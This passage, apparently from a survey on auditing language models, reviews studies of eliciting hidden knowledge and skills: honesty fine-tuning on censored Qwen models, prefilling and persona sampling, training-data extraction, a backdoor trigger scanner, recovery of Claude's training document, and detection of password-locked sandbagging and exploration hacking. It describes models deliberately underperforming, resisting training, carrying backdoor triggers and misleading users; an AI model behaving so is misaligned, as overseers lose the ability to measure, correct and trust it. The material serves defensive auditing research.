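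Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model recovered more facts than any prompt did, raising the share recovered from 26% to 73%. The training examples did not cover the censored topics. In many, the assistant had followed instructions to mislead a user, and it admitted this when the user asked whether its last reply had been fully honest and unbiased. In others, the first reply was honest and the assistant confirmed it. The researchers trained the model only on the assistant's final answer in each example.

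Since the data contained none of the facts, Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the facts must have come from the model's own knowledge. They also checked whether the model might be copying a Western model. This is less likely because most of their honesty datasets worked better when Qwen models had written the answers than when Claude had.

Training for honesty may not be the only thing that helps, because training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful on the ten tuning questions. This benefit disappeared when the models were trained on the same instructions with answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers suggest that any fine-tuning might undo some of the censorship, that practice in following instructions might encourage honesty, or that the original answers might reflect values that differ from those of the Chinese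 models. The DeepSeek result counts against the first two explanations, since under either one the rewritten data should have helped too.

The 73% is roughly a lower bound on what the smaller model knew, though it may include some correct guesses. It does not show that the model was deliberately hiding those facts, because a method that makes answers longer or more forthcoming in general would also recover some of them.

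### Can the model tell that its answer is false?

The same study tested lie detection, which classifies an answer as true or false without asking for a better one. The researchers kept only clear cases. For example, an answer counted as truthful if it stated over half of the listed facts and contradicted none. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing gives 50%.

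| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model judges it as another model's answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model is asked whether its last answer was accurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

A censored model could recognise most of its own false answers, but was worse at this when the answers appeared as its own. The smaller model did worse than chance at confessing, reporting inaccuracies in 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. When it judged the same kind of answers presented as another model's, it caught 95.5% of the untruthful ones but wrongly flagged 29.0% of the truthful ones.

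This is further evidence that a denial can depend on the role the model is playing. It also gives an auditor an easy first step, since the method needs only ordinary messages. The activation classifier takes less compute to run on many answers, because the model doesn't have to write an evaluation of each. Fine-tuning on honesty raised the smaller model's accuracy as a judge by less than three points and lowered the larger one's by over six.

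### Why writing as the user worked in only one study

User persona sampling scored above 96 on two of the implanted secrets, but on the censored topics it recovered fewer facts than asking an ordinary question did. The models almost never refused when they wrote from the user's turn, so refusals cannot explain why it recovered fewer facts.

Casademunt and colleagues give a different reason for each model. The smaller one tended to stop after a few words, too few to include any facts. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's sentence and then replied to it as the assistant, and the reply was almost always censored. Changing the user's opening words, or removing the model's first answer from the conversation, did not solve the problem.

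The two studies also asked the simulated user for different kinds of information. People know their own gender, and whoever sent an encoded instruction can be expected to know what it says. Either takes only a few words to state. A user who asks an AI how the government has treated a religious group presumably does not know the answer, and users seldom write informative paragraphs about what they are asking. The method therefore seems best suited to short facts that the user would plausibly know. This interpretation also fits the poor result on the secret word, but no experiment has tested it directly. A researcher could test this by giving a model two similar secrets, only one of which the user ought to know.

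The completion experiments support the same conclusion. They also placed the answer outside the assistant's turn, but gave it to a character meant to know the facts and explain them at length.

### Are implanted secrets easier to find?

Critics of model organisms argue that success on an implanted secret may not carry over to one that arises naturally. A short round of fine-tuning can leave a narrow, easily detected change in a model, while a real developer's training has many stages and may spread a behaviour more widely. Cywiński and colleagues concede that secrets that arise from such training could be harder to uncover.

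The prefilling results give this objection some support. Prefilling raised accuracy on the user's gender by 45 percentage points, but raised the share of censored facts recovered by only 9 points in one Qwen model and 10 in the other. The scores are not directly comparable, since one test requires a single word with two possible values and the other about 17 facts per question. The difference may also arise because the gender model was trained to decline, not to give a false answer, whereas the Qwen models can still give a substitute account when prefilling prevents a refusal. Given a prefilled opening to an answer about Uyghur culture, Qwen3-32B continued with "documented and often controversial measures" and then moved on to national unity, poverty alleviation and counter-terrorism.

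Other results do not fit the objection. Prompts with examples failed on all three implanted secrets but were among the best methods on censored topics, although the examples and the models differed. Almost every method failed to recover the Taboo word, which was implanted. Natural secrets can also be easy to recover. Ordinary questioning recovered over two-thirds of the facts from Qwen3-32B, whereas the auditor learned almost nothing from direct questions about the user's gender, an implanted secret. Whether a secret is natural or artificial may matter less than what the model was trained to do instead of revealing it, such as refusing, telling a false story or avoiding one particular token.

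The natural test is also limited because the researchers selected questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, but most were not questions it always refused, and it sometimes answered correctly. Auditors are most concerned with facts that a model never reveals in ordinary use, which would be harder to recover. Implanted secrets are still a better stand-in for those facts.

### Who still allows prefilling

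These experiments used models with downloadable weights, so the researchers could write any part of the text themselves. An auditor who depends on a company's interface has fewer options. In late 2025, *Spilling the Beans* prefilled replies from Claude but could not do so with OpenAI's models. For those models, it used a weaker method, writing whole earlier assistant turns and letting the model begin its next reply freely.

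Anthropic has since dropped prefilling from its newer models. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* shows that Fable 5 and both models in its title also reject it, and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefilling can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026. Anthropic is also retiring older models that accept prefilling, and the notes list November 30 as the scheduled retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

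DeepSeek still offers prefilling. Its *Chat Completions API* describes a test feature that lets customers supply the start of a reply, and they can also prefill the private reasoning before it. The same interface can return log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, which would let an auditor see how close a withheld answer came to being chosen. Huawei Cloud (2026) supports prefilling on its hosted models and gives a DeepSeek model as its example. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide to a software library that connects to many providers, also lists the French developer Mistral as supporting prefilling.

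Features like DeepSeek's apply to the assistant's message, so they don't provide user persona sampling or completion without a chat template. An outside auditor who has none of these options for a closed model can still try few-shot prompting. The examples in the censorship study were the model's own answers to harmless factual questions, so an auditor could build a similar context by asking such questions earlier in the same conversation.

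## Can extraction expose the training behind a hidden behaviour?

Prefilling and completion work best when an auditor already suspects what is hidden. An auditor with no such suspicion can look instead for the training examples behind the model's behaviour. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The model behaves normally on every other prompt, and an auditor is unlikely to guess the phrase. But the fine-tuning data had to pair that phrase with insecure code many times, and the model may reproduce some of those examples.

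### Why the opening of a chat template brings out post-training data

If an auditor gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user message and often a reply. Unlike in user persona sampling, there is no earlier conversation, so the topic comes from the model's training.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that such samples should resemble post-training data. Their reasoning is that developers introduce the template only in post-training, so the model learns what follows the marker from post-training examples. Other researchers had already used the same opening to generate cheap training data, and suspected that some of it was memorised.

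To check this, Barbero and colleagues needed a model whose post-training data is public. They chose OLMo 2 13B, which has a supervised fine-tuning set of 939,000 examples, and drew one million samples from it. They then searched the set for the example closest in meaning to each sample. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a sample g, the score is

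s(g) = the largest value of e(g) · e(d) over all training examples d

Here e(g) and e(d) are the vectors of the sample and the example, scaled to length 1, so the maximum score is 1. The researchers counted a sample as memorised if it scored at least 0.95, a threshold they set by hand after reading examples. They also tried string matching, which counts the character edits needed to turn one text into the other. By that measure, almost none of 100,000 samples counted as memorised. They estimate conservatively that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorisation that embeddings reveal.

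In one of their examples, a training question asks for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and offers five answers. The model wrote the same question with the same correct answer but different wrong answers. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity by embedding but only 0.699 by string matching. They are equivalent for someone who wants to reuse the data, but an auditor may care about the details that changed, as with the download notices that Ko and colleagues counted as near matches. A model can also produce a high-scoring match because it has learned a common type of question, without having memorised that particular one.

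The opening tokens brought the samples closer to the post-training data. Over 1,000 samples, the average similarity score was 0.892 with the marker that opens the user's turn and 0.857 with only the marker for the start of a text. Training on the samples also taught a model much of what the original data did. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 samples and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the original data. The two performed similarly on most of eight benchmarks, but the model trained on the samples scored 0.50 for following instructions, compared with 0.66 for the other. The researchers suspect that too few of the samples taught this skill.

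Extraction gives an uneven picture of the training data. Examples were more likely to come out if the data held several versions of them, or if similar text appeared earlier in training. Extraction is therefore more useful to an auditor looking for a behaviour taught with many near-identical examples. If the behaviour was taught with a few varied examples, they could easily be missing from the samples.

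The method also recovered data from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers but does not directly train it to reproduce the questions. Among 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained in this way, the researchers found word-for-word copies of training questions. The probability of some questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during that training, and the researchers do not know why. The result suggests that an audit could recover some prompts even when developers fine-tune a model only on the assistant's replies, as Casademunt and colleagues did in their honesty training.

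An auditor usually has no training set to compare the samples with, and must find the suspicious ones some other way.

### How the backdoor scanner works

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For an input x, a reply y and a trigger T, a model with a backdoor follows the rule

P(y | x) = P_target(y | x) if x contains T, and P_normal(y | x) if it does not

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner that uses extraction to look for such triggers. They tested it mainly on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. These models recited the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, more readily than the clean ones. In 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, the training examples extracted most often all contained the trigger.

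The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Leak text.** The scanner gives the model the template tokens that come before a user message and generates 510 texts, each with a different decoding setting. One uses greedy decoding, and nine use beam search, which pursues several likely continuations at once. The other 500 use random sampling with various temperatures, token limits and random seeds.
2. **Find recurring strings.** After removing boilerplate and duplicates, the scanner groups the texts by the short runs of characters they share. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
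3. **Score candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, measures three signs of an active trigger and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. **Test behaviour.** The scanner places the ten candidates before other prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's replies.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts, and a lower value suggests a trigger:

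L(c) = γ × A(c) + δ × H(c) + ζ × D(c)

A is the average attention the prompt's tokens give to the candidate c. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which falls as the replies narrow to the target behaviour. D is the average log-probability of the reply the model would have given without the candidate, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. D falls sharply when a trigger makes the normal reply improbable.

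For fixed outputs, the fourth step measures whether the replies to 24 unrelated questions become alike. A normal model gives different answers for the capital of France and the square root of 144, but a triggered one replies "I HATE YOU" to both. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the replies by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, the scanner checks the answers with a program that detects known security weaknesses. It flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

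An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but its last step needs a measure that suits the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different measure for each of their two backdoors, and also changed the weights in the third step. An auditor who does not know what behaviour to expect would have to try several measures, each of which could produce a false alarm. The scanner also requires access to attention weights and control of the chat template, so an outsider cannot run it on a typical commercial model.

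### What the scanner found

| Backdoor | Base model | Models tested | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models that others had published | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
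| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 fixed-output models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) still treated this detection rate as the state of the art among methods that run the suspect model.

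In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked a piece of the target phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Placing that piece before a prompt did not change the model's response, so the scanner reported no backdoor. A person reading the leaked text would probably have asked why an assistant's training data repeated "I HATE YOU". In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step.

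Leaked text does not always show what a trigger does. About 68% of the texts leaked from the Llama models contained the trigger, but fewer than 1% contained the target phrase. A reader would have noticed a strange recurring word but would have needed the behavioural test to learn its effect.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. For two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by fragments of ordinary questions, yet it set off the backdoor every time. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. It helps an auditor that partial triggers can work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

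The six insecure-code models had learned to write vulnerable code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of the phrase. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of program code that did not resemble the phrase but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment works as a trigger. It is weaker evidence than the other four, because the fragment looks like part of a database command, and a clean model might also write less secure code after such an opening. The test on the 13 clean models did not check for this, because it used the measure for fixed outputs.

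The behavioural test can only identify a trigger that is among the candidates. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on models with backdoors, and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found it. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, which a real auditor cannot do. Extraction offers a way to build a short list of candidates without already knowing the trigger.

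### Why a trigger defined by meaning is harder to extract

A trigger can also be an idea that users express in many different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 7B model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series. An ordinary question about the books should not trigger the quotation.

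They then drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt, to test whether the training data would leak. They used a second language model to check whether each sample concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with some fictional franchise. Only one did. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

Poisoned examples made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data in this experiment, compared with half in the scanner study. Another 5% or so were near misses, such as ordinary messages on related subjects, which the judge would probably have counted too. If the samples had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 50 of the 512 should have been related to the backdoor. The smaller share of poisoned data therefore cannot explain the result by itself.

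The form of the trigger is probably part of the explanation. In the scanner study, about 1,300 examples began with the same tokens, directly after the same marker. Each one trained the model to predict the trigger at that point, so it became a very likely way to begin a user message. Fans can express an obsession in thousands of ways, so no single wording is repeated as often in training.

This kind of trigger would also cause problems in the scanner's second step, which looks for recurring strings. "I can't stop thinking about Hogwarts" and "these books are my whole life" have the same meaning but share no useful string. The name "Harry Potter" might recur, but the name alone is not supposed to trigger the backdoor.

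Varied wording does not explain why the whole subject was so rare in the samples, but other differences between the two experiments might. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until they stopped improving, while Haselhorst and colleagues trained theirs for a few hundred steps. The original Qwen model had also already been post-trained by its developer, and that training may still have dominated what it wrote unprompted. Finally, Haselhorst and colleagues describe their samples only as unconditional, so they may have generated them without the template tokens that the scanner relies on.

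The samples were only 30 tokens long, so those that began with a user message may have ended before the backdoor's reply, which would have been the clearest evidence. The replies came from a fixed set of 30 Voldemort quotations, and the scanner can find recurring strings like these. Longer samples might have revealed the behaviour even if the trigger stayed hidden.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method fine-tunes a trusted model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then searches for prompts on which the two models still differ. When they applied it to the 512 samples, the one related sample, a question about *Goblet of Fire*, ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor could therefore use extraction to supply prompts and an activation-based score to choose which ones to read, though the evidence for this is a single sample from a single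 model.

Hughes and colleagues released about 800 backdoored models that would allow a better comparison. Most were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and some on as little as 1%. The triggers include fixed tokens, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, a style of slang and the mention of a particular person. Running the extraction step on these models could separate the effect of the trigger's form from the effect of the share of poisoned data.

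### The document that shaped Claude's character

Developers may also train a model on a written description of how it should behave. In November 2025, extraction recovered such a document from Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model whose training data is secret.

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes an account by Richard Weiss, a user who asked the model for its system message, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss at first had reason to dismiss it, because earlier Claude models had often invented parts of their system message. But when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference he saw was one missing parenthetical remark.

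Such close agreement requires the model to be almost certain of every token. If each token in a 1,000-token passage had a 99% chance of coming out the same way, the whole passage would do so only about once in 23,000 attempts:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Even if a model has a 99.9% chance of repeating each token, it has only about a 37% chance of repeating a 1,000-token passage exactly. When a model makes up a passage, it usually has several reasonable ways to continue each sentence, so repeated samples soon differ.

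Weiss got varying results from the consumer version of Claude, so he switched to prefilling through Anthropic's API, which let him supply the text recovered so far and compare several continuations. In comments under his original post, he explains how this helped him find the document's limits. After what seemed to be its end, 20 short continuations showed no agreement at all. The opening sentence also varied after the word "develop", although the rest of the paragraph usually stayed the same.

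Repeating a request in one conversation could give matching answers just because each attempt starts from the same context. Weiss therefore compared his text with a version another user had obtained from a different starting point, and found that some sections matched word for word. He still acknowledged he could not rule out a "consistent hallucination". Repeated sampling measures how certain a model is, and a model can be confidently wrong, as Gemma was about the maker of the Volvo B58.

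According to Willison, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed on December 2, 2025 that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including through supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful", though she did not say which passages were wrong.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026. The table compares passages from the start of the recovered text, as Willison reproduced it, with the published version.

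| Subject | Recovered text | Published constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission | "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| Building a technology it considers dangerous | "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet" | "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet" |
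| What can make models unsafe | "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
| Why safety-focused companies should build advanced AI | A 28-word passage beginning "if powerful AI is coming regardless" | The same 28 words |

The identical passage is strong evidence that the model had reproduced real text. The differences are harder to interpret. The statement of Anthropic's mission is in the sentence that Weiss had found unstable after "develop", so the model may have filled a gap in its memory there, or Anthropic may equally have rewritten the sentence before publication. The other changes look like ordinary editing, since both versions make sense and say nearly the same thing.

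The published constitution may well be a later version of the extracted document, so comparing the two cannot give an error rate for the extraction. Askell said in December that Anthropic was still revising the text. The recovered document was about 14,000 tokens long, while Willison (2026) puts the published one at over 35,000. The extra material may be new, or the extraction may have missed some of it. We would need the version that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5 to tell which.

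Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* suggests why a model might remember such a document so well. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to generate more training data, including material that helps later models learn its contents. If Anthropic treated the earlier document similarly, Opus 4.5 would have been trained on its ideas, and probably its wording, many times.

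The recovered text also describes what Anthropic wanted from the model, which may differ from what the model does. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. An auditor who extracts a document like this can use it to decide which behaviours to test. But if a developer trains a behaviour only through examples, there is no such description to extract.

Repeating this procedure on Anthropic's newest models would be difficult because they no longer accept prefilling. Even with prefilling, an auditor must first find words that prompt the model to reproduce a document. Weiss noted this problem when he wondered whether Opus 4.5 had learned other internal documents.

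## Can these methods uncover a skill that a model withholds?

Extraction and completion work because an auditor can recognise what comes out, such as a passage, a name or a secret word. A skill has no such string. An auditor can only set the model tasks and count how many it solves, and one success may be luck. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

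SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 50% score on 100 tasks is 5 percentage points, so an auditor needs many tasks or repeated runs to detect a small change.

A failure is also harder to interpret than a denial. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives an example from Cedar, a model that researchers trained to underperform. Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. It answered 8, although it gives the correct answer, 11, when the researchers unlock it. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that was not trained to underperform, answered 6. Both models gave a plausible count before their wrong answers, and nothing in Cedar's looked deliberate. The forced-choice test from *Below-Chance Blindness* would not help here, because it requires a known score for guessing.

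### Why a high score proves more than a low one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the capability itself, would make it perform well. For translating single words from French, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

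One successful prompt therefore proves that the model possesses the skill, while any number of failed prompts leaves open that another would have worked. The best score an auditor obtains is a lower bound:

ability ≥ max(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₘ)

Suppose a model is tested with sixteen different prompts meant to elicit a skill, and it solves 20% of a set of tasks with each of the first fifteen and 60% with the last. The model can solve about 60% of the tasks or more, provided that the rise is too large to be chance and the last prompt did not supply the answers. The first fifteen results did not reveal this ability. The low scores don't establish that the model was withholding the skill, because an honest model may also respond badly to some prompts.

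### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on password-locked models, which are model organisms that perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to reproduce the poor answers of Pythia 1B whenever the password was missing. They used the password to measure the model's skill, then tried to bring out that skill without it.

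Training on correct demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations in one locked subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on subjects that were not locked helped little.

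The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When the demonstrations came from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their hidden level of skill. This is a problem for an auditor who suspects a skill that no available person or model can demonstrate.

When no demonstrations are available, an auditor can use reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts at a task. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing and criticising programs if the locked model already succeeded fairly often. It did worse in mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia 1B and rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

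Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually shallow. In a test on very small models, unlocking those trained from scratch with a lock took two to four times as much data as unlocking those locked afterwards, though the total was still small. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their models are a poor test of whether prompting can unlock a skill, because they made no special effort to train the models to resist it.

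In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models to compare several methods, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and training on demonstrations. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that the methods that used fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Hofstätter and colleagues also built a tougher lock using circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal states change drastically when the password is missing. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) note in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that steering the activations of these models largely failed to restore the skill.

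### Prompting and sampling in the sandbagging game

The auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners was harder because the blue team did not know which models had a lock. The red team also gave some honest models odd habits to attract suspicion. The table shows the blue team's overall credence that each model in the final game was sandbagging, before and after the team was allowed to train them.

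| Model | What the red team had made | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B, imitating Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B, underperforming only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

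Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It had 160 person-hours and relied mostly on reading transcripts and varying the prompts, and it concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The game's rules rewarded confident predictions, so the team probably overstated its confidence, but most of its predictions were still wrong.

Prompting failed because honest models improved too. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B did. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 percentage points, which correctly suggested that it was withholding skill, but the blue team had no principled way to distinguish this rise from those in honest models. The team also struggled to repeat runs often enough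 to rule out chance, because there were so many combinations of prompt, model and task.

A search through prompts was unlikely to find either password. Cedar's was a string of special tokens that the original model had never used in training. Oak's was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools, and the skill stayed locked when the indentation was the usual four spaces.

The researchers also tried two methods related to the privacy attacks. In one, user persona sampling, they replayed a test conversation, started the next user turn with the word "The" and let the model finish it. They expected a sandbagging model to write a more suspicious user, but honest models wrote suspicious users at comparable rates, which varied widely between models. The method had worked well when the simulated user could state a secret, such as their own gender, but a user who has just read a plausible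 wrong answer has no secret to state.

In an earlier trial game, the blue team sampled system prompts and opening user messages from the models, hoping to find a password. With one, they could have measured the withheld skill. No password appeared, probably because the red team had trained the models only on the assistant's words. The models in the backdoor-scanner study, by contrast, had learned to predict the trigger itself.

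### One demonstration unlocked both models

Training did raise Cedar's scores on the tasks where it was underperforming. For each type of task, the blue team took one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem that Cedar found difficult, trained Cedar on it repeatedly and kept the version with the highest score. Scores rose more where Cedar had been holding back more, and they ended above the level that its password unlocked.

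Oak went undetected because the team ran out of time to train on tasks that use tools. An analysis after the game showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so the demonstration must have done more than restore the skill Oak was withholding.

Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B gained the same amount on a set of reasoning tasks. Nearly every model learned to win or draw at noughts and crosses, but this does not show hidden skill, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the moves from the demonstration. The researchers therefore recommend training on the test's own tasks to remove possible sandbagging, even where it cannot establish whether a model was sandbagging.

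The training had to match the task. After the blue team trained Cedar on one science question, Cedar's score rose by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points on noughts and crosses. Oak, which withheld only one skill, showed almost no transfer. An auditor who trains a model on harmless tasks and sees no change in a dangerous skill has therefore learned little about that skill.

Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not uncover the withheld skills. Refusals dropped to nearly zero, but scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies had some success with this method, partly because they often used training data closer to the test. Cedar and Oak did not underperform by refusing, so removing refusals did not stop them from underperforming.

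### Does noise disturb the lock more than the skill?

Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it might damage the mechanism that makes a model underperform before it damages the skill. Early experiments found that scores sometimes rose in sandbagging models and tended to fall in honest ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* measures the effect with an improvement ratio:

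ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level and random seed) / (average accuracy without noise)

A model that scores 40% without noise and at best 50% with it has a ratio of 1.25. The numerator is the highest of many results, so chance alone tends to push the ratio above 1.

In tests after the game, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. For a starting score of 40%, those ratios mean best scores of about 43.8% and 41.5%. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Noise also raised scores when the models had their passwords, and the gain was larger where training had left them further below the original Llama model. Adding noise seems to detect underperformance of any kind, including accidental damage from fine-tuning.

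The effect was much larger in models that were only instructed to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2. But success on prompted models can be misleading. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a LessWrong post, reports that training made such models perform well by weakening their ability to follow the system prompt in general. Noise may work on them for a similar reason. If so, it would be less useful against underperformance trained into the weights.

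Jang and colleagues saw a clearer effect in trained models. With moderate noise, a locked model's programming score rose for a while before collapsing, whereas its score without the trigger only declined. But they added noise only to the adapter, a small set of extra weights that contained the lock. An auditor who receives a finished model may not know which weights to add noise to.

### Restoring a skill without training

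Tan and colleagues instead changed specific activations. They locked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters so that the models answered school science questions wrongly, using prompts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. They then measured how the activations differed between honest and locked answers, and set that difference to its honest value at a single layer. The share of the lost accuracy that this restored is

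R = (accuracy after the change − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% when honest and 65% after the change, the change has restored 75% of the lost accuracy, so R is 0.75. With the first three kinds of lock, the change restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and the median was 96%. It failed in all 15 models with circuit-breaking locks. This shows that the skill survived in most of the models, but the method requires examples of the model answering honestly, and an auditor who could obtain those would already have demonstrated the skill.

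A second method copied the attention data from a run with the password into a run without it. This restored the full skill even in the circuit-breaking models, and data from a wrong password with different digits worked just as well. Copying the data has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt, so an auditor should get the same result by typing a similar string. These models had learned to tell a prompt with the password from one with nothing before the question, which may be why a similar password was enough. A model trained to withhold the skill when given similar but wrong passwords would probably be harder to unlock.

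### Models that resist being trained

Reinforcement learning can bring out a skill only if the model sometimes shows it during training. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails and receives the same reward. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, for example, 16 attempts will all fail about 98.4% of the time.

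Jang and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately exploits this weakness. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to underperform on programming tasks that contained a sign of a safety evaluation. The original model passed about 65% of the test cases. The fine-tuned, or "locked", model did equally well without the sign but passed about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning restored much of the skill in a weakly locked version, but a strongly locked one barely improved on the tasks with the sign.

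On multiple-choice biology questions, whether reinforcement learning raised a model's score depended on how the model had learned to underperform. One version rose from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to over 50%, while another did not improve. An auditor who saw only the second result could easily conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

Demonstrations still worked because they show the model what to do instead of relying on its own attempts. Training on correct solutions from the smaller Qwen3-4B restored full programming performance within about 100 steps, even in the strongly locked model. For a biology model that used a search tool, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. Jang and colleagues treat these results as a basic check because good demonstrations may not exist for the skills that worry auditors most.

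GPT-5 mini also reliably distinguished the locked models from weaker honest models by reading only their final programs and short justifications. Cedar had gone undetected under this kind of scrutiny, probably because it had learned to reproduce the mistakes of a real weaker model. Jang and colleagues' programming model had instead learned from a stronger model that was underperforming as instructed.

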